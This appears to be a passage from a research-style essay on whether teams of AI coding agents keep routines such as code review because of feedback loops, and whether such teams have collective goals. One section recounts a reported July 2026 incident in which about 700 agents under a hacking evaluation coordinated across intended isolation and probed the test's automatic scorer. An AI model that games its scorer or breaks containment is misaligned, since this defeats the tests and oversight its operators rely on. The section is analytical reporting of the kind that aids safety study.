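U₁ is the information that only the first agent's guess provides, U₂ is the information that only the second's provides, R is the information that either provides, and S is the synergy. For example, suppose that both agents guess high in the next round if exactly one of them guessed high in this round, and otherwise both guess low. If the two agents' guesses in this round are independent and equally likely to be high or low, one guess alone doesn't help us predict the next round, but the two together determine it, so all the information is synergy.

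Riedl compared each group's synergy with the amount found after shuffling its data. About 5% of groups should have passed this test by chance, but 37% passed with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. The third prompt instead made groups more stable. After Riedl corrected for time trends and chance, the guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only under this prompt.

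Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, and synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy (the R in the equation) were both high, which suggests that agents need to share a direction as well as differ from one another.

Even if coordination helped groups succeed, success could not have maintained it, because the game ended as soon as a group hit the target. Agents could still use the messages "too high" and "too low" to correct their total, but this need not have sustained the differences between them. Those differences came at least partly from the prompts. One agent, trying to complement its teammates as the third prompt instructed, wrote that its guess of 8 would help cover the lower part of the range if others guessed 9 or 10.

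### Forgetting and keeping notes

Feedback that reaches agents only through their context is lost quickly. Ashery and colleagues' agents had access to five past games, and the pricing agents to 100 periods. If the coding agents read only the last 50 changes and make ten a day, a fault that a reviewer caught more than five working days ago no longer affects them, except through what they copied or wrote in the meantime.

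A short memory lets a team drop a useless routine within days, but it can also hide the reason for a useful one. Suppose an unreviewed change has a 30% chance of containing a fault, and the team's record covers its last 50 changes, 45 of which were reviewed. There is a 17% chance that none of the other five contains a fault, in which case the record will contain no evidence that skipping reviews is risky. If all 50 were reviewed, the team has no unreviewed changes to compare them with. The routine then depends on precedent or intention, unless agents skip enough reviews to see the faults return.

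When the company shuts the team down, the context is lost, so results can influence the next run only if something stores them. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with a persistent memory, which keeps selected information after a context has ended, and memory files that pass to later agents. According to Fish and colleagues, this kind of memory has become a standard part of language-model agents. If a reviewer catches a fault in March, a note stored in a file can lead to a review in June.

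The form of the notes affects which process they support. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the record of earlier programs with written reflections on them, the share of new programs that matched an earlier one fell from 30.5% to about 12%, below the 16.3% the model produced with no memory. Reflections may therefore weaken precedent, but they can also leave out information a model could have learned from. In Song and colleagues' number puzzles, a method based on written reflections solved 44%, while one that used the full record with scores solved 90%.

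A note can also outlast the benefit that led to it. Suppose the coding agents write "always get a review" after a month in which reviews caught many faults. Later teams that follow the note will keep reviewing even if reviews become useless, just as agents with frozen weights would. If the month was unusual, later teams will inherit a mistake like that of the mouse that gave up blackberries after one bad meal. If the agents instead kept a file of the faults in reviewed and unreviewed changes each month, later agents could notice that the benefit had gone, provided they kept updating the file and some changes still went without review.

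## How to test whether the benefit maintains the pattern

A record of faults in reviewed and unreviewed changes can show that reviews help, but not that this benefit keeps the agents reviewing. Kincaid treats these as separate claims that need separate tests. The company could test the first by leaving randomly chosen changes unreviewed. The second is harder to test because, as *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* stressed, it concerns what a causal relation itself causes. The company has to change whether reviews help, then see whether the agents' reviewing changes.

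This test is much easier to run on AI agents than on villages, because the company can start the same team a hundred times from the same files and change one thing. Interfering with the team also carries little risk. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that the things sociologists study do not cease to exist when somebody tampers with their parts, whereas organisms tend to.

### Six tests and the rivals they exclude

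The most direct test is to remove the benefit but leave the agents free to carry on. The company could install a program that silently repairs every fault a reviewer would have caught. Agents could still ask for reviews, but the reviews would make no difference. If the agents go on reviewing long after they would normally have dropped a useless routine, the benefit was not maintaining it, and habit, copying or an instruction probably was. The repairs have to be silent because agents that read about them could work out that reviews were pointless. Shutting down the channel through which agents request reviews would prove nothing, because reviewing would stop regardless of what had kept it going.

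If reviewing does decline, the company may have caused this in some other way. For example, its repair program might slow the merging of changes, and agents might skip reviews to make up the time. To rule this out, the company can cut the path by which results reach whoever keeps the routine going. Depending on the suspected loop, it would stop sending fault reports to the agents, hide them from the manager who chooses between teams, or remove faults from the score used in retraining. Removing the benefit should then make no difference to reviewing. If reviewing still declines, the cause is a side effect of the repair program or a path the company missed. Cutting one path at a time also helps show which loop is operating.

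Withholding reports has the side effect of giving agents less to read. The company could instead send each team another team's fault reports. The agents would read as much as before, but their own reviews would not affect the reports they read.

A routine may also last only because nothing has interrupted it. To test this, the company could block reviews for a week, delete every mention of them from the agents' notes and messages, and then allow them again. If the routine comes back, inertia alone doesn't explain it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa count this kind of recovery as one of two signs of goal-directed behaviour. But recovery alone is weak evidence that the benefit is responsible, since even pricing programs with random tables usually returned to their old prices after a forced cut. To show that the benefit matters, the routine also has to return more often in teams whose reviews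 catch faults than in teams whose reviews have become useless.

The benefit that maintains the routine may not be the one the company has in mind. Reviews catch faults, but agents also learn from them what their teammates are working on. To test which benefit maintains the reviews, the company can offer a functional equivalent, such as a testing tool that catches the same faults in less time. This tests for the other sign of goal-directed behaviour, reaching the same goal by different means, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call plasticity. If agents replace reviews with the tool, but not with a similar-looking tool that catches nothing, then catching faults probably maintained the reviews. If they keep reviewing after they have had time to try the tool, the reason may be the information they get about one another's work.

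Timing can rule out a loop without any experiment. Suppose reviews rose from 10% of changes to 90% in four weeks, and the company has measured that the good results of reviews multiply the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed changes by 1.1 each week. The ratio rose from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which would take this loop about 46 weeks. In four weeks, the loop would have raised the share of reviewed changes only to 14%. Something else must have spread the routine, although the loop might help to maintain it now. If a routine appeared and spread after the last retraining, preventing faults cannot have spread or maintained it through retraining.

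Finally, a loop may depend on a benefit to individual agents, with the benefit to the team as a by-product. The company can test this by changing who repairs faults. In some teams the agent that wrote a faulty change repairs it, and in others a randomly chosen teammate does. Reviews save each team the same amount of work, but the agent that wrote the change gains more from them in the first arrangement. If reviews last only in the first arrangement, they last because they protect the agent that asks for them, and the team is like Williams's herd of fleet deer. If they last equally well in both, and fade only when the team as a whole stops gaining from them, the benefit to the team is the better explanation.

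### A two-by-two experiment

Removing the benefit and cutting the feedback path are more informative together than separately. In a hypothetical experiment, the company starts 400 teams from identical files, in which agents already review most changes, and randomly assigns 100 teams to each of four conditions. Reviews reduce faults in half of the teams, while the silent repair program makes them useless in the other half. Within each of these groups, half of the teams receive a report on every finished change, listing its faults and how long it took, and the rest receive no reports. Nobody retrains the agents or intervenes during the run. The routine counts as having persisted if the agents review more than half of the changes in the fourth week.

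| | Reviews reduce faults | Reviews do not reduce faults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop running | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Loop cut | 88% | 87% | 1 point |

Removing the benefit lowered persistence by 50 percentage points when agents could read the results and by 1 point when they could not. The 49-point difference between these effects is the evidence for a feedback loop.

Some of that contrast could be chance, so the company needs to know how much it would vary if somebody repeated the experiment. The variance of a proportion p measured over n runs is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the contrast is the sum over the four conditions:

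(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 100 ≈ 0.0055

The square root, 0.074, is the standard error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34 to 64 points. With ten runs in each condition and similar percentages, it would run from about 3 to 95 points. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the teams shared a file of notes, one team's unlucky week could affect many others, and 100 runs would provide less information than 100 independent ones.

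Other explanations of the routine would lead us to expect different results. The percentages below are illustrative:

| What keeps agents reviewing | Loop running: useful / useless | Loop cut: useful / useless | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 88% / 88% | 88% / 88% | 0 |
| Copying | 85% / 85% | 85% / 85% | 0 |
| Direct instruction | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 0 |
| Reasoning from news of the repairs | 90% / 40% | 90% / 40% | 0 |

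If reviewing were a habit fixed in the agents' weights, neither its usefulness nor the reports would affect whether it lasted. The same would be true if agents were copying old requests for review, but then deleting those requests would make the routine less likely to last in all four conditions. If agents were following a direct instruction, nearly every team would keep reviewing until somebody removed the instruction.

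The last row shows why the company needs the teams without reports. Suppose news of the repair program leaked, and the agents worked out that reviews were useless. They would stop reviewing whether or not they received reports, so the difference would be 50 points in both cases. If the company tested only teams that received reports, it would mistake the agents' reasoning for a feedback loop.

In the invented results, the routine lasted almost as often without reports (88%) as it did when reports showed that reviews helped (90%), so the agents did not need to hear of good results to continue, at least for four weeks. The feedback loop mainly eliminated useless reviews, presumably because agents that skipped one read that they had saved time and nothing had gone wrong. The results therefore support the claim that the routine would be much less likely to last if it stopped being useful and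 the agents could find out, but not the claim that agents would soon stop reviewing if they heard nothing about the results. The routine also survived in 40% of the runs where reports showed that it was useless, so habit or copying must have helped to maintain it.

Removing the benefit made almost no difference once the loop was cut. This matters because, if the benefit still had an effect with the loop cut, whether the loop seemed to increase that effect could depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the rate of persistence had been 98% with the benefit and 90% without it while the loop was running, and 60% and 50% once it was cut. The benefit would then matter slightly less with the loop running if measured in percentage points (8 against 10), but much more if measured in odds, since it would multiply the odds of persistence by 5.4 with the loop running and by 1.5 with it cut. If the benefit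 has no effect at all once the loop is cut, both scales give the same answer.

### Why observation misleads

In normal operation, the company sees only one of the four conditions, the one in which reviews are useful and the agents receive reports. The routine lasts 90% of the time in this condition, but habit could produce almost the same figure. Watching more teams in this condition would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show how often the routine would have lasted if the reviews had been useless.

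A third factor can also mislead a company that compares its teams. Teams whose reviews catch few faults may have stopped reviewing only because they do simple work to deadlines too tight to allow it. Kincaid proposed controlling for possible common causes. For example, the company could compare only teams with similar deadlines. This works for causes the company has thought of and recorded, whereas random assignment also deals with the others. The level of faults is a poor guide as well, because a feedback loop of the kind Stinchcombe described can hold it nearly steady.

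Kincaid also suggested borrowing a method from biologists, who look for correlations between traits and environments. In one version, a researcher argues that a trait would be the best solution to a problem in the environment, that selection would establish the best solution, and that the trait is present. For the coding agents, this argument is circular, because the second step assumes that useful routines become established, which is what the company wants to find out. The correlations are more convincing if they are varied. If teams with many hidden faults use reviews, teams with clashing edits use locks on files, and teams with unclear instructions ask more questions, it is harder to find a single other factor that explains all three correlations. Kincaid acknowledged that real processes may be complicated enough to require more sophisticated models and statistics.

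### What agents say about their reasons

Unlike villagers in an old ethnography, coding agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, often including their reasons. Suppose an agent writes, "I'll ask for a review to catch faults." At best, this is evidence of what the agent expected. The company wants to know whether the agent would have kept asking for reviews if they had stopped catching faults, and the agent may not know. In the invented experiment, agents could truthfully write this sentence in all four conditions, including the one where reviews were useless and the agents received no reports.

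The sentence could also spread by copying, along with the routine. If earlier training made the agent inclined to ask for reviews, the agent might have no record of that training, so it could be honest and still leave out the main cause. The company could count how often agents give this reason in each condition. If the reason is just as common in teams that later abandon reviews as in teams that keep them, it does little to explain why the routine lasts.

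Written records are more useful for tracing which information reached which agent. If an agent never opened a fault report, the report cannot have influenced it directly. The records can therefore help the company decide which paths to cut, but the company still has to cut them.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability acted together against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it concluded that their main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI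 analyst classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and it warned that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they studied.

This evidence does not settle whether several possible feedback loops operated. The agents found no general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, so success at this could not have sustained the effort. Smaller successes might have, since the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. But that rise would also fit copying, or agents working out for themselves that the breakthrough was promising. METR did find that one convention for exchanging messages spread partly by copying. Earlier training might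 also have reinforced cooperation, since one researcher said the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents. METR's own investigation did not cover that question. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so METR could not run it again with the results hidden or changed.

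## From a function to a purpose of the collective

Even a perfect version of the company's experiment would show only that agents keep reviewing because reviews catch faults. Catching faults would then be a function of the routine, but the team might still have no goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, yet it isn't trying to do anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses this example to distinguish the standard by which a part with a function can malfunction from the standard by which something with a goal can fail to achieve it. A glacier also changes its surroundings, but neither standard applies to it.

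The difference affects what we should expect if reviews stop catching faults. If only the routine has a function, the routine may die out. If the team has the goal of reducing faults, it should look for another way to reduce them.

Philosophers use "agent" for anything that pursues goals. It is an open question whether the programs that developers call AI agents are agents in that sense, and a further question whether a team of them is one.

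### Learning from later effects

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action requires learning. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever it sees red pellets. Something in its visual system responds to red pellets, and it came to cause the pecking partly because it responds to them. Dretske counts the pecking as an action for this reason.

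Butlin thinks this is too permissive, because an image classifier would qualify. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it labels a picture, receives the correct label, and has its weights adjusted to make that label more likely. Patterns inside it come to respond to pictures of pandas and cause the answer "panda". AlexNet has learned in the way Dretske requires, but it does not pursue any goal.

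This kind of training is supervised learning. The feedback gives the right answer, and the next picture does not depend on the last answer. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a reward, and what it does changes the situation it faces next. It may therefore have to accept a loss now to reach a situation where it can gain more. Q-learning, the method that the pricing programs used, allows for this by revising the estimated value of each action in proportion to

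R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ, usually below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a coding agent's estimate for asking for a review is 0. It asks, loses 1 point by waiting, and reaches a situation where its estimate for the best action is 10. With γ at 0.9, the expression is −1 + 9 − 0 = 8, so the agent's estimate for asking rises despite the lost point.

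Butlin argues that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that was sensitive to their later effects. A robot programmed to run a maze efficiently does not qualify, because it learned nothing. A program trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner's every move does not qualify either. It would behave in the same way, but its training depended only on whether each move matched the example. A reinforcement learner with frozen weights still has goals, in Butlin's view, because its past learning still explains what it does.

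He ascribes these goals to whole systems because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over a series of steps. A combination of weights inside the system may have a function, as a heart does, without having a goal.

### Can a team have such a history?

Butlin discusses single systems, but the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained seem to fit his account. Each message changed what other agents read and did next, the tasks lasted for hours, and training adjusted everything the agents wrote according to the team's total reward. The training did not need to record which situations each message led to, because Butlin accepts learning methods that keep no such record, provided that those situations affect the total reward from which the system learns.

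However, each member meets the same conditions. A reviewer may have learned to comment because comments led to a higher team score, in which case raising the team's score is the reviewer's own goal. The team may have no goal beyond this. The case for a collective goal is stronger if the members' habits make sense only together, for example if one agent has learned to write quick, careless drafts because another has learned to correct them. But one could still describe careless drafting as the first agent's means to a high score and treat the second agent as part of its surroundings. Training on a shared score is compatible with both descriptions.

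Teams trained in other ways have a weaker claim to having a goal. If the company rewards each agent only for its own speed, the agents may have goals, but their training doesn't give the team one. If new agents learn to imitate all the transcripts of an earlier team, they are like Butlin's imitator. Imitating only successful projects is a borderline case, because the training is supervised but the company selects the transcripts by how each project turned out. Anyone who counts that selection as part of the learning process has some reason to say that the resulting team has a goal.

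A search over team designs looks more like a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best, and pulling one lever does not change what the others offer. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are generally not agents, because they need not exploit the effects of their choices on later situations. A search program that tries ten designs and keeps the best one works in much the same way. The winning design's features have functions, but the team has not learned anything from the search.

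### Staying on course

An older tradition identifies goals from present behaviour instead of history. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, takes two marks of goal-directed behaviour from Ernest Nagel and the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is the ability to find that course from many different starting points. A homing torpedo has both, since it corrects its path when a current pushes it aside and can reach its target from many launch positions. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa's version of plasticity concerned different means rather than different starting points.

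Nagel realised that persistence and plasticity were not enough to establish goal-directedness, because a ball released anywhere on the lip of a bowl also ends up at the bottom and returns there if nudged. He therefore required an independent mechanism that does more than follow simple natural laws, such as the speed governor on an engine. McShea replies that a governor obeys natural laws as much as a ball does, so this requirement gives no principled way to distinguish them. He treats persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness, not as a definition of it. The pricing programs that returned to their old prices even when their tables were random resemble the ball.

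McShea's own theory is that something larger and external guides nearly everything goal-directed. A sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. Its brain matters too, but without the field the turtle would not know which way to swim. McShea concludes that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree, because the surrounding ecology steers them, although nothing intends the result.

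On this theory, competition could steer a whole industry towards code review, and the trend would be goal-directed even if no team had a goal. The theory is therefore too permissive to determine whether a particular team has one. A manager who reinstated reviews every time they lapsed would also make the routine persistent, but the goal would be the manager's. Persistence is evidence that the collective has a goal only if the agents' own interactions restore the behaviour when it lapses.

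### What a group believes and wants

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A coding team might meet these conditions with a list of known faults, a target for reducing them, and a procedure for assigning repairs. But a heating system arguably meets them too, so how demanding the conditions are depends on how sophisticated the states have to be.

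A familiar puzzle about voting shows how a group's judgements can differ from its members'. Suppose three agents merge a change early only if it is both safe and urgent:

| | Safe? | Urgent? | Merge early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes separately on safety and urgency and acts on the results, it merges the change, although two of its three members would not. An observer could predict the team's behaviour better from its recorded judgements and its rule than from the number of members who favoured merging.

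List thinks that suitably organised groups, such as firms, courts and states, really are agents, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what these groups do. Fourie contrasts this with an objection by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who held that a group's actions always originate with its members. In his view, people literally have beliefs and intentions because they have conscious minds, while a group only behaves *as if* it had beliefs and intentions.

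If coding agents are not conscious, Velasquez's argument implies that they, like their team, have purposes only in the "as if" sense. The argument then gives no reason to prefer the members' purposes to the team's, and only people, such as the operator, would have purposes in the literal sense.

### Acting differently if the effects were different

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. This test can be applied without asking what a system has learned in the past. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

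Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now make the ice so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows about the ice will switch. It will also switch if the cheese usually moves to the left.

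A further experiment makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops caring about the ice, so reaching the right-hand square was only a means to the cheese.

The coding company can use the same reasoning. In its invented experiment, useless reviews declined only where agents received reports, so the system adapts only if it includes the reports. To test whether fewer faults is the goal, the company could have someone else repair all faults, so that they no longer took up the team's time. If the agents then stopped caring whether reviews caught faults, catching them was only a means to saving time.

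Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about frozen systems. If a heater were changed so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Both accounts consider a system's origin, but Kenton and colleagues ask what the process would have produced in other circumstances, while Butlin asks how the system actually learned.

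Kenton and colleagues' test also depends on how the investigator describes the system. They acknowledge that if the model leaves out the cheese, reaching a particular square will look like the mouse's goal. They represent the rule behind each variable, such as how the mouse chooses, as a separate variable, which they call its mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that one can draw essentially the same causal model without these extra variables, and the test then finds no agent. It proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

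Groups pose a special difficulty. When a person and a robot share a goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly classifies all their decisions as the work of one agent. The researchers regard this as an error for later work to fix.

### When one agent is a good model of many

Sharing a goal does not by itself make two agents into one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an example in which two coding agents must each choose a file format. The team scores 1 point if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if they differ. Both agents want to maximise the team's score. But if both use the old format, neither can raise the score by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent choosing for both would pick the new format.

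Jørgensen and colleagues say that a group is a collective agent when treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent successfully predicts what it does. The two coding agents fail this test. They would pass if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then switch to the new format.

A group can also have a goal that none of its members has. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's only goal is to choose the action the critic rates highest, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Suppose action A leads to a good state 80% of the time and action B 30% of the time. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic rates A at 0.74 and B at 0.34, so the actor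 chooses A. If the reward probabilities are swapped, the ratings become 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor switches to B.

An observer who knew nothing about the two parts could predict both choices by assuming the system wanted the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could describe the system as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved, for a simple one-step version, that this description gives the right predictions when the surroundings change. Similarly, a coder that tries only to satisfy its reviewer and a reviewer that tries only to predict users' complaints could together act to reduce complaints, even though neither is trying to do so.

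Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a collective goal. It requires that each member follow a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever happens to the rules that govern everything else. Under two further conditions, the group cannot be an agent except in a trivial sense. (Anything at all is trivially an agent if we say that it likes every outcome equally.)

One condition is that the description of the group must distinguish the different situations its members face. Otherwise, a group whose members follow fixed rules could seem to adapt. For example, if agents always review large changes and never small ones, a manager who counts changes without recording their size will see the share reviewed rise when the changes get larger. The other condition is that every change the group-level model allows must correspond to something that could happen to the members or their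 surroundings.

This result seems to apply to a team of agents with frozen weights, but those agents can still read that reviews have become useless and stop asking for them. We could call that a change of rule, from "review everything" to "review nothing". Or we could say that the agents always followed one rule, "review if recent reports show that it helps", in which case the theorem would imply that the team has no goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises this ambiguity. Since the company wants to know whether the team's habits will change from month to month, it is more useful to treat each month's habit as the rule and the reports as the cause of any change in it.

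### Five countries and a thousand voters

Prediction can be a matter of degree. To show how one might measure that degree, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution, up to a point, but were harmed by the world's total pollution. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed individual citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated the results. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent with its own preferences. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in citizens' preferences would change the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 others.

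They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to be honest, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under the median rule, it takes the middle vote. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors below are sums over the five countries:

| Voting rule | Error, treating countries as agents | Error, predicting no change | Difference |
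|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was almost guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives exactly the kind of formula the researchers had assumed for countries. The median vote is a better test, because nothing in the set-up ensured that a country would behave as if it had preferences of that form. With a random dictator, the outcome depends heavily on who is chosen, so neither method could predict it well.

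The comparison does not show how much the assumption of agency contributed. Predicting no change is a weak baseline, and a neural network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and discuss teams of language models without testing any.

### A team with no past

The two approaches give different answers about a team that has just formed. Suppose the company takes ten agents from different suppliers this morning and gives them a shared list of faults. By noon they are reviewing one another's work. When they read that a new test catches the same faults, they stop reviewing, and when the test breaks down, they start again. Someone who treated the team as one agent that wants few faults would have predicted all of this.

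For Jørgensen and colleagues, that is enough to make the team a collective agent, at least as far as the predictions continue to hold. If we extend Butlin's account to groups, the team is not yet an agent. Its members may have goals from their own training, but the team has not learned anything as a team. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. He thinks swampman would not be an agent at first, because he has no history of learning.

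Now suppose the company creates a second team by copying all the weights and notes of one that learned together over many projects. By analogy with Butlin's frozen learner, the copy keeps the original's goals, because the original's learning still explains what the copy does. If the new team's files happened to be identical to the copy's, Butlin's account would still classify the two teams differently, although no experiment on their future behaviour could distinguish them.

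That is a serious drawback if the company wants to know what a team will do. A team that will work around obstacles to reach some outcome needs the same precautions whether it acquired this tendency yesterday or over a year. But history matters when the company asks why the team is organised as it is, or whether it is failing. If the copied team starts approving changes unread, it is failing at something the original learned to do. The coincidental team would also have changed if it did this, and perhaps disappointed its operator, but it has no past success of its own to fall short of.

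A purpose in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense is similar to resilience in Pettit's sense. A team can therefore have a purpose that does not explain how its reviews began or why they have lasted.

### Whose purpose is it?

Even when a routine clearly serves a purpose, that purpose may belong to the operator or to individual members rather than to the collective. The company can find out whose purpose it is by making their interests conflict. If the company decides that speed matters more than reliability, and the teams it keeps change accordingly, the routine served the operator's purpose. If agents abandon reviews as soon as skipping them improves their own scores at the team's expense, the routine served the members' purposes. The purpose more likely belongs to the collective if the team keeps finding ways to reduce faults when the company replaces individual members or blocks one method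 after another, and if no manager or single agent directs the response. The team's other habits should also support that aim, since Okasha requires a unity of purpose that a group with conflicting habits lacks.

By these tests, the owner of the purpose usually differs among the four loops. The case for a collective purpose is strongest for retraining, provided that the company rewards the whole team for the results of long tasks. That purpose may be to earn a high score, which can differ from achieving what the operator wanted the score to measure. When an operator chooses between finished designs, the operator does the adapting, much as a thermostat's designers do the adapting for the thermostat.

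Market selection can work even if no company adapts, but it gives a purpose only to a company that also adjusts in response to its profits. A team of agents can acquire a purpose during a run if it responds as a unit to changes in what its actions achieve, even if each agent is following its own instructions.

The table gives the likeliest owner when each loop operates alone:

| Loop | What it retains | At which level | For how long | Whose purpose |
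|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on results | Habits stored in the weights | Each agent, even when the score is the team's | Until further training changes them | The collective's, if the whole team is rewarded over long tasks; otherwise the members' |
| Selection by operators | Instructions and team designs | The whole team | Until the operator chooses again | The operator's |
| Survival in markets | Companies and the routines they keep using | The company | Often years | Nobody's from survival alone; the operator's if the company adjusts to its profits |
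| Adaptation during a run | Messages and notes | One agent's context or a shared file | Until the context is lost, or longer if notes survive | Usually the members'; the collective's if the team adapts as a unit |
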